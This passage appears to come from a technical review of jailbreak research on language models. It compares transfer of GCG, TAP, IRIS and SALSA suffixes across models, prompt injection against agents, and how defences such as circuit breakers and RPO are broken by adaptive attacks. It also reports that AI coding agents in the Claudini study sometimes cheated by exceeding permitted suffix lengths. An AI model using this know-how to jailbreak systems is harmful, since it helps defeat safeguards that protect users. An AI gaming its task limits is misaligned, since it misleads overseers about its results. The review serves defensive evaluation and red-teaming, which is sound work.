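| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

These rates come from 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. They include only searches that had succeeded at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B, so they are higher than the rates for an arbitrary injection. In the full test on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 23.0% of the time with injections for one task and 24.1% with universal ones.

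Within the Qwen family, universal injections transferred better than injections made for one task. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three-quarters of their success rate on the source model, compared with two-fifths for single-task injections. An injection that works on many tasks probably depends less on the details of one prompt, which may also make it depend less on the details of one model.

The largest Qwen model has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model and was still vulnerable, so size doesn't explain the sharp drop outside the family. But some of the receiving models may be hard to attack by any method. GPT-5, for example, also resisted attacks developed directly against it.

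Those direct attacks used TAP, the rewording method from the HarmBench tests, which needs only black-box access. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's universal injections succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG, and a universal search took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time.

TAP's advantage over GCG depended on which model wrote the injections. Universal TAP beat GCG comfortably when GPT-5 wrote them, but with GPT-5-mini its success rate on Qwen3-4B fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's.

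GCG's gradients seem to have contributed little here. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlists with random token proposals on two of the four groups of tasks and kept the rest of the search. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and standard GCG about 25%, which suggests that the gradient predicted an agent's behaviour poorly, at least with this model and budget.

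These results should not stand in for results on ordinary suffixes. When Hofer and colleagues put all 30 tokens after the instruction, the attack succeeded only about 3% of the time on one group of tasks, compared with 14% when they split the tokens before and after it. Their criterion for success was also stricter than in most jailbreak tests.

### Studies that report strong transfer

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4o with a single string found on Llama 3 8B. The method, IRIS, adds a term to the search's loss that penalizes activity along the refusal direction. IRIS can be combined with different search methods, and the choice of method greatly affects the result.

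The highest rates come from combining IRIS with AutoDAN, which starts from a jailbreak prompt written by a person and evolves readable variants of it. AutoDAN alone succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o. IRIS combined with GCG succeeded on 22%, compared with 2% for ordinary GCG. IRIS clearly improved GCG, but the 76% is mainly evidence about readable prompts developed from a handwritten one. The meaning of a readable prompt can carry over to another model, which may not be true of a string of fragments.

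*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trains a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that earlier GCG searches had found on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The generator produces new suffixes in a fraction of a second. Each request is tried with 100 of them and counts as a success if at least one works. By this measure, the attack succeeds on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% of requests to GPT-4o.

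The table compares results on the same two commercial models, although the versions of GPT-3.5 may differ. It leaves out AutoDAN.

| Attack | Suffixes tried per request | Judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna and Guanaco (Zou and colleagues) | 1 | Refusal phrases | 47.4% | |
| GCG on Llama 3 (Huang and colleagues) | 1 | Llama Guard 2 | 20% | 2% |
| GCG on Llama 3 (Huang and colleagues) | 50 | Llama Guard 2 | 70% | 2% |
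| IRIS with GCG on Llama 3 | 1 | Llama Guard 2 | 86% | 22% |
| SALSA | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 99% | 45% |

Every attack with results on both models did far better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4o. Similarly, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a universal suffix on Vicuna-7B that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they describe its success on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models as low. A high success rate on GPT-3.5 is therefore little evidence that a suffix will work on other commercial models.

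The number of tries explains much of the remaining difference. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, SALSA succeeded on 5% of requests with one suffix per request, 48% with 15, 73% with 25, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100. If each suffix had an independent 5% chance of working, the rates would be 54% with 15, 72% with 25 and 92% with 50, so most of the 96% comes from repeated attempts with weak suffixes. Meade and colleagues applied one suffix to every request and found almost no transfer to this model, which is compatible with SALSA's 5% rate.

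By the same arithmetic, a success rate of 0.6% per suffix could produce the 45% on GPT-4o if every request were equally vulnerable. Real requests vary in vulnerability, so the average rate per suffix could be higher, but it is probably far below 45%.

With 100 answers per request, a judge also has 100 chances to flag a harmless one. Rajput and Subramanyam tested an older generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, also with 100 answers per request. In its usual form, trained on suffixes from Llama-2-13B-Chat, it succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, so the judge's mistakes and GPT-4o's ordinary compliance can't account for much of SALSA's 45%. The exact figures still depend on the judge. On a second set of harmful requests, SALSA's success rate on Llama-2-13B-Chat was 85% with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as the judge and 97% with the HarmBench classifier.

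The choice of source models, as well as the number of tries, can determine whether a study reports strong transfer or almost none. Huang and colleagues' ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on only 2% of requests to GPT-4o, even when any of 50 suffixes could count. But GCG had also succeeded on only 2% of requests to Llama 3, the model used to find these suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam began with suffixes that had already worked on their source models, which came from three model families. AmpleGCG-Plus's success on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 22% when it was also trained on Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes.

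Huang and colleagues also found that transfer depends heavily on the choice of suffix. They made 50 GCG suffixes, each for a single request, and tried every one on all 50 requests. The best suffix for each receiving model succeeded on 94% of requests to Vicuna and 82% to one version of Mistral, compared with 50% and 22% when each suffix was tried only on the request it was made for. Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 remained fairly low. Finding the best suffix this way takes 2,500 responses from the receiving model, so an attacker would need plenty of access or a lucky choice to match these figures. For the commercial models, Huang and colleagues tested the chosen suffix on 50 new requests.

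### Similarity between models

If two models process text in similar ways, a suffix that exploits one may also exploit the other. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They collected each model's activations for 10,000 harmless instructions and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of every instruction. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, their similarity is

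$$\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

Two models score highly if they place the same instructions close together, whatever the size of their activations.

Angell and colleagues then gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten responses to each. They measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether at least one response from another model would be harmful. The prediction was good for every highly similar pair of models and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to help transfer without being necessary for it. This measures how predictable it is which prompts transfer, not how many do, and most of the 33 methods were not suffix attacks.

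They also changed the similarity directly by training the source model on the receiving model's answers to harmless instructions, in three pairs of models from different families. They mixed in the source model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one pair, training Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks from the retrained source models, including suffixes from new GCG searches, transferred better in all three pairs.

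This supports Zou and colleagues' 2023 suggestion that Vicuna's training on conversations with ChatGPT might explain why suffixes found on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better, on average, than suffixes from their other source models.

Training on another model's answers appears to increase transfer. It is harder to show that the increase in similarity is responsible, because the same training also changes the source model's style and choice of words. Angell and colleagues note that similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern. Training the source on a third model's answers would be a useful control, since it would change the source without making it imitate the receiving model.

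Wertheizer and colleagues found a more complicated pattern with GCG suffixes and a different measure of similarity, based on the models' activations for harmful requests. Suffixes transferred better between more similar models within the same family (rank correlation 0.91), but somewhat less well between more similar models from different families (−0.34). Three other measures of similarity also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively across them.

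The two studies measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the negative correlation between families weakens any simple claim that similarity causes transfer. Models in one family share a tokenizer, much of their training data and often their safety training, which could produce both the similarity and the transfer. The correlations also come from only 13 models, which form 78 pairs. Each model appears in 12 of those pairs, so a few unusual models could have a large effect on the results.

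Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to make their activations for harmful requests less similar to those of another model. On Mistral-7B, this reduced the success of GCG suffixes from other models from 36% to 1.1%. But the full training method also pushed activations towards refusal and made most direct attacks on the retrained models less successful, so it may have made them more robust in general. Reducing similarity alone also lowered success to near zero, but training strong enough to do this damaged the models' ordinary answers, so the suffixes may have failed because the models could no longer answer coherently.

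### Strength on the source model

A suffix that barely works on its source model is unlikely to work on others. IRIS provides the clearest comparison because it changed the objective while keeping the source model and search method fixed. The new objective raised GCG's success on Llama 3, the source model, from 2% to 58%. Transfer to Vicuna rose from 12% to 82%, and transfer to two versions of Mistral rose from 44% to 90% and from 8% to 90%. Transfer to Llama 2 rose only from 0% to 8%, so a suffix that works well on its source can still fail on a resistant model.

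Angell and colleagues measured strength by grading complete answers and averaging the grades over ten responses. A low loss reflects only the opening of the answer, and Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline while the loss was still low. The average grade is probably a better guide to transfer because it also depends on what the model writes after the opening. IRIS may succeed for a similar reason, given the evidence that suffixes work partly by suppressing the refusal direction.

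Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. They describe Llama as the more strongly aligned of the two, but the result doesn't establish that searching on a resistant model produces stronger suffixes. Qwen was also the easiest of their four models to attack with its own suffixes, so the difference may come entirely from the receiving model. A fair comparison of source models has to test all their suffixes on the same receiving model.

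### What a failed transfer means for black-box testing

Someone testing a commercial model from outside often has to use suffixes from open models. If the suffixes fail, the commercial model may be robust, but the open models may also have been too different from it or the suffixes too weak. Relying on one source model can be misleading. On GPT-4o, a tester using AmpleGCG-Plus with suffixes only from Llama-2-13B-Chat would have measured a 1% attack success rate, while one who added suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco would have measured 22% with the same number of tries.

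GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in Hofer and colleagues' main test. GCG injections transferred from open models succeeded less than 1% of the time. Universal TAP injections, developed by querying GPT-5 itself, succeeded 4.7% of the time, but at least one of four attempts worked on 30% of the task combinations. A tester who relied on transferred suffixes would have missed most of these weaknesses.

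Testers should report how often each suffix works on the model it was developed on. They should take suffixes from several model families and choose among them without looking at the final test requests. They should also attack the model being tested directly through queries. Even for a single suffix, a small test leaves a lot of room for error. A suffix that fails on all 25 independent requests could still have a true success rate as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

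Reusing a published suffix is an even weaker test. Zou and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. A developer can block a known string without making the model more resistant to new ones. Meade and colleagues give this as one reason for drawing few conclusions from their own tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their other reason is that outsiders cannot see which filters and system messages are used with a commercial model, so a refusal may not come from the model itself.

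## What a low success rate says about a defence

A suffix may fail to transfer because it came from the wrong model, and a search run on a defended model may fail because the search was too weak. Some defences, such as SmoothLLM and perplexity filters, act on the prompt, while others change the model's weights or add to its instructions. Most of these defences sharply reduced GCG's success rate in their inventors' own tests, but stronger attacks later broke several of them.

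### Training on searched suffixes

Adversarial training with GCG is slow, because every update to the model can make the old suffixes useless. Mazeika and colleagues made it faster in R2D2 by improving old suffixes instead of starting again. In each of 500 rounds, their program takes eight prompts from the pool of 180, runs five GCG steps on their suffixes and updates the model. Every 50 rounds it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Making 4,000 suffixes from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

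Each update lowers the sum of three losses. If $x$ is a prompt with its suffix, $t$ the target phrase and $r$ a fixed refusal, the sum is

$$-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)-\log p(r\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first term penalises the model for making the target phrase likely, and the second for making the refusal unlikely. The third is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful.

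GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model and 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat on a wider set of HarmBench requests than the 200 self-contained ones. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers. Mazeika and colleagues compare this with 6.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. But *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) gives 7.6 for what appears to be the same comparison model, so the loss of quality may be three times as large.

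### Training against shifted embeddings

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over tokens. It moves the embeddings of a harmful request a short distance, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer most likely, and trains the model to refuse there. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe the standard objective. If $e$ stands for the request's embeddings and $\delta^{*}$ for the most harmful shift that moves no token's embedding further than $\epsilon$, training minimises the average of

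$$-\alpha\log\frac{p(\text{refusal}\mid e+\delta^{*})}{p(\text{harmful answer}\mid e+\delta^{*})}-\log p(\text{good answer}\mid\text{ordinary prompt})$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between safety and usefulness. Gradients work well on embeddings, so this method is much faster than R2D2. Training took less than 17 minutes for each of six models and changed only a small part of their weights.

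Most shifted embeddings match no text that anyone could type, so it is not obvious why they should help against suffixes. Fu and Wang study a simplified linear transformer that solves regression problems and prove an upper limit on its error under a suffix attack. This limit falls as $\epsilon$ grows. The proof makes the effect plausible in chat models but does not predict its size.

The table shows their results for GCG and for usefulness. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer over an older OpenAI model's.

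| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

The attack success rate and the win rate both fell on every model. Mistral's attack success rate was only 7.4%, but the model had become bad at answering anything, so some of the attacks may have failed for that reason.

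Fu and Wang add a penalty that evens out the scale of the embeddings in different directions. The penalty raised the win rate on Vicuna from 36.7% to 65.1%, with GCG at 16.4%, but lowered the win rate on Llama-3.1 further, to 29.7%.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers target the harmful answer instead of the attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues train a model so that its activations during harmful text no longer resemble those of the original model, which derails the answer. If $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the new one, the loss on harmful text is

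$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right)$$

If $h$ is $(3,4)$ and $h'$ is $(4,3)$, the loss is 0.96. If $h'$ is $(4,-3)$, at right angles to $h$, the loss is zero. On ordinary text, a second loss, $\lVert h-h'\rVert$, penalises changes to the activations. In principle, the developer must collect examples of harmful answers but need not anticipate the prompts that might produce them.

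The table gives some of the success rates that Zou, Phan and colleagues report on HarmBench requests. The average covers ten tests, including the one with no attack.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
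| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Shifted embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 is the better defence for Mistral against GCG, but across all the attacks tested, attacks succeed three times as often on average against R2D2 as against the other defence. R2D2 trains the model on GCG suffixes, so testing it only with GCG overstates its robustness. The defended Mistral and Llama models also lost less than 0.1 points on MT-Bench.

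Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon repeated the test with shifted embeddings. Their attack success rate was 100% on both defended models, compared with 15.7% and 9.6% in the original test. Their rates were 57.2% and 51.7% before they allowed 20 responses per request, which accounted for part of the increase.

Schwinn and Geisler call this attack unrealistically strong for closed models. Success with shifted embeddings shows that the original test was too weak, but it doesn't prove that a working suffix exists. Schwinn and Geisler also point out that unrestricted attacks of this kind should nearly always succeed, so a success rate as low as 9.6% was a reason to suspect the test.

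### Reminders and protective suffixes

A developer can also add protective text to the prompt without changing the model's weights. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) surrounded the user's message with a fixed reminder to answer responsibly, and the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 67.2% to 19.3%.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) found a smaller benefit. The reminder reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, but PAIR's only from 72.8% to 67.2%. With the reminder in place, plain requests succeeded about as often as the handwritten jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks added almost nothing and the 35.9% was mostly the model's ordinary compliance. All these jailbreaks used natural language, so the figures don't measure the reminder's effect on searched suffixes.

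*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested how well a fixed instruction defends against adversarial suffixes. It used a harmless rule, that the model must not output the word "purple", so a program could check for violations without a judge. On Llama-2-Chat, an instruction stating the rule stopped 86.3% of the suffixes found by a search run without the instruction. When the search was rerun with the instruction in place, the instruction stopped almost none of the new suffixes. A tester who reused the old suffixes would have reported a 14% attack success rate, even though the instruction gave hardly any protection.

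Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, search for the protective text too. Their method, RPO, produces a 20-token string that the developer places after the user's message. It resembles an adversarial suffix, except that the search makes a refusal more likely. If $x$ is the request, $a$ the attacker's change to the prompt and $d$ the defender's suffix, the aim is

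$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ \big[-\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x,a,d)\big]$$

The defender looks for the suffix with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a shop can choose between two protective suffixes and expects three kinds of attack. The losses are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.2 with the first suffix, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with the second. The first has the lower average loss, but an attacker will pick the third attack and reduce the chance of a refusal to 30%. With the second, that chance never falls below about 50%, so the defender chooses it. Zhou and colleagues define the attacker's choice slightly differently, as the change that makes a compliant answer most likely. This will often, but not always, be the change that makes refusal least likely.

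The search works as follows:

1. Take 25 AdvBench requests, with the current protective suffix in place, and apply GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks. For each request, keep the attack that makes a compliant answer most likely.
2. Use gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for the protective suffix, test 64 candidates and keep the one that makes refusal most likely.
3. Repeat the second step up to 500 times, choosing the attacks again every 50 steps.

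Zhou and colleagues say that finding a protective suffix takes about an eighth as much computation as finding a GCG suffix, because models already tend to refuse. But they tested 64 candidates per step and GCG normally tests 512, which alone would explain an eightfold difference.

With RPO, GCG's success rate on JailbreakBench was 0% for all six models tested, but none of the four other defences let through more than 7% of GCG attacks on any model. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded only 2% of the time even with no defence. The defences differed more against PAIR. On Vicuna, RPO cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16%, while SmoothLLM cut it to 47%. With RPO, handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded on 70% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 79% without it.

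On HarmBench, RPO reduced GCG's success on Llama-2-7B from 31.9% to 6.7%, but PAIR's success on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. Ordinary answers also became slightly worse. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.57 to 5.96, and models sometimes mentioned the strange suffix in their replies.

Zhou and colleagues' theory guarantees an improvement only against the attacks used in the search. They warn that protection may weaken against stronger attacks, but their printed bound improves as stronger attacks become more common, which looks like a sign error.

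They also ran GCG for 500 steps with the protective suffix in place. The attack succeeded on 1% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama-2. This was a careful test by the standards of the time, but it made the defence look stronger than it was.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

In a static test, the tester fixes the strings or the method before considering the defence, whereas in an adaptive attack, the tester redesigns the attack for that defence. Running ordinary GCG on a defended model falls in between, because it generates new strings with the same method.

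Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing a defence with reused strings or a generic search with little compute is not enough. They attacked 12 published defences using gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

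| Defence | Earlier result | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| RPO | 6.7% (GCG on Llama-2-7B) | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Circuit breakers | 2.5% (GCG on Llama-3-8B) | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign, training to ignore planted instructions | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, and the lowest attack success rate was 71%, on a detector called PIGuard. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors do not explain the results. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

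These results refute the claims of near-complete robustness, but they do not show that the defences were useless. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large amount of computation and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence could force an attacker to use ten times as much computation, and the attack could still succeed 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

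They also did not test R2D2 or continuous adversarial training. They note that in image recognition, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks were continually updated against the model. Both methods update their attacks in this way, so the failure of the 12 defences does not show how well these two would work.

A GCG failure is strong evidence that a defence is robust only if GCG rarely fails against weak defences. Suppose that half of new defences are robust, and that GCG fails on all of those and on 80% of the weak ones. After a failure, the chance that a defence is robust rises only from 50% to 56%. If GCG failed on just 10% of weak defences, the chance would rise to 91%. The results for the 12 defences suggest that the true failure rate on weak defences is closer to 80% than to 10%. These defences are not a random sample, though, since researchers are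 probably less likely to publish a defence that fails its first tests.

### Better searches on the same model

Two other studies show how much a result can depend on the search. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) audited SecAlign, an earlier version of the Meta-SecAlign defence. The attack tries to make a model print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. On a defended Llama-3-8B, a universal suffix from standard GCG succeeded on none of 198 new prompts, while a suffix from their stronger search, Checkpoint-GCG, succeeded on 75.3%.

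Standard GCG failed even with the same number of steps, so a larger budget would not have exposed the problem. More test prompts would not have exposed it either. Zero successes in 198 attempts normally means, at the 95% confidence level, that the true success rate is below 1.9%. That bound was correct for the suffix, but it greatly understated how vulnerable the model was.

The auditors used information from the defence's training that outside attackers normally lack, so the audit tested whether weaknesses exist, not what an ordinary attacker could do. But the universal suffix also worked on 63.9% of prompts when they transferred it to Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model from the same broad family. Suffixes found on defended Mistral and Qwen models did not transfer to Meta-SecAlign-8B at all.

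*Claudini* (2026) used AI coding agents to improve the search. The agents wrote, tested and revised new search programs, starting from a library of 33 earlier methods. They developed the best programs on small, unrelated models, with random tokens as targets. On 50 new prompts for Meta-SecAlign-70B, these programs succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. In a separate run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that checks messages for harmful content, the agents raised success on 40 new requests from 48% to 80%.

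The agents improved mostly by combining and tuning old methods, with few fundamentally new ideas. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with GCG alone, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the whole library. The agents also cheated at times, for example by exceeding the permitted suffix length, and those changes did not help on new targets. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

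Nasr and colleagues call current gradient searches unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. *Claudini* shows that much of this unreliability comes from how people run the searches. Even its earlier methods did well against a hardened model once tuned. Nasr and colleagues' own gradient search reached a 96% success rate against the RPO defence, where a standard one had reached 1% or less.

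However, *Claudini*'s tasks were well suited to gradients. The model had to produce a short, fixed output, so a low loss meant success. A long harmful answer or a series of agent actions is a less definite target for optimisation. Hofer and colleagues found that random token proposals did at least as well as gradients in attacks on agents. Nasr and colleagues' advice therefore seems sound for agents and long answers, but a tuned gradient search is a serious test for short, fixed outputs. A single GCG run with default settings is weak evidence of robustness in either case.

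### One position in the prompt

A suffix tests only the end of the user's message, however good the search. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inserted five tokens at each possible position in 50 AdvBench requests and optimised them with 100 GCG steps per position. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the position with the lowest loss was never the end.

This is partly expected, because the end is only one of many positions. If each request had 15 equally good positions, the end would be best for about three requests in 50. The chance of it never being best would be only about 3%, so the end was probably worse than average in this test. But the test used short strings and short searches, and it measured loss instead of harmful answers. In fuller tests across several models and search methods, choosing positions for each request raised success rates by 14% on average.

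### Keeping the baseline

GCG is still worth running because a developer whose defence fails the test can reject or repair it before running slower tests. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the test, whereas a competition between hundreds of people is hard to repeat.

Suffix tests are also useful for comparing versions of the same model. Suppose a shop keeps 200 prompts with suffixes attached, and the old version of its assistant complies with 4 (2%) while the new version complies with 16 (8%). If the prompts are independent, the increase is too large to attribute to chance, and finding it took only 200 responses and no new search for suffixes. The cause might be a change in training or a mistake in the chat template. A saved set can miss new weaknesses, so the shop should run a fresh search from time to time.

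The test needs a control in which the same search attacks the undefended model. If the search also fails there, as it nearly did on Llama-2-7B in Zhou and colleagues' tests on JailbreakBench, a low success rate on the defended model is no evidence that the defence works. The tester should also keep some prompts private. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

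### Reporting the attacker's cost

A tester can choose a target result and report how much an attacker has to spend to reach it, instead of reporting a success rate at one budget. In July 2026, FAR.AI did this for four commercial models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its toolkit combines known jailbreak techniques at random and tries the combinations on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

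| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, over $14,000 |

A simple version of the calculation shows what these figures mean. If each candidate costs $c$ to test and a share $q$ of candidates are universal jailbreaks, finding one costs $c/q$ on average. If $n$ independent candidates all fail, $q$ is probably below $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level, so the cost is probably at least

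$$\frac{c\,n}{3}$$

At $1 per candidate, 900 failures would give a lower limit of $300, and 9,000 would give $3,000 for the same model. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise gives a statistical lower limit where the search found nothing. The $14,000 figure therefore partly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did, and the two strongest models could differ greatly.

The resources an attack needs per success are easier to interpret than its success rate, and they allow comparisons between different kinds of attack. They can also make a low success rate look less reassuring. GCG has a 2.5% success rate against circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, which at 20 minutes per search comes to about 13 GPU-hours per success. That is little compute for an attacker who would accept an answer to any of the requests, though one who needs a particular answer might never get it.

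The cost of jailbreaking a model depends on the attacker's tools as much as a success rate does. FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker who already has its toolkit, and for some models expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks from the test. It describes the leaderboard as a floor and does not certify any model as secure. A GCG success rate has the advantage that anyone with the model's weights can check it, so a developer of an open model could reasonably report both the rate and the cost.
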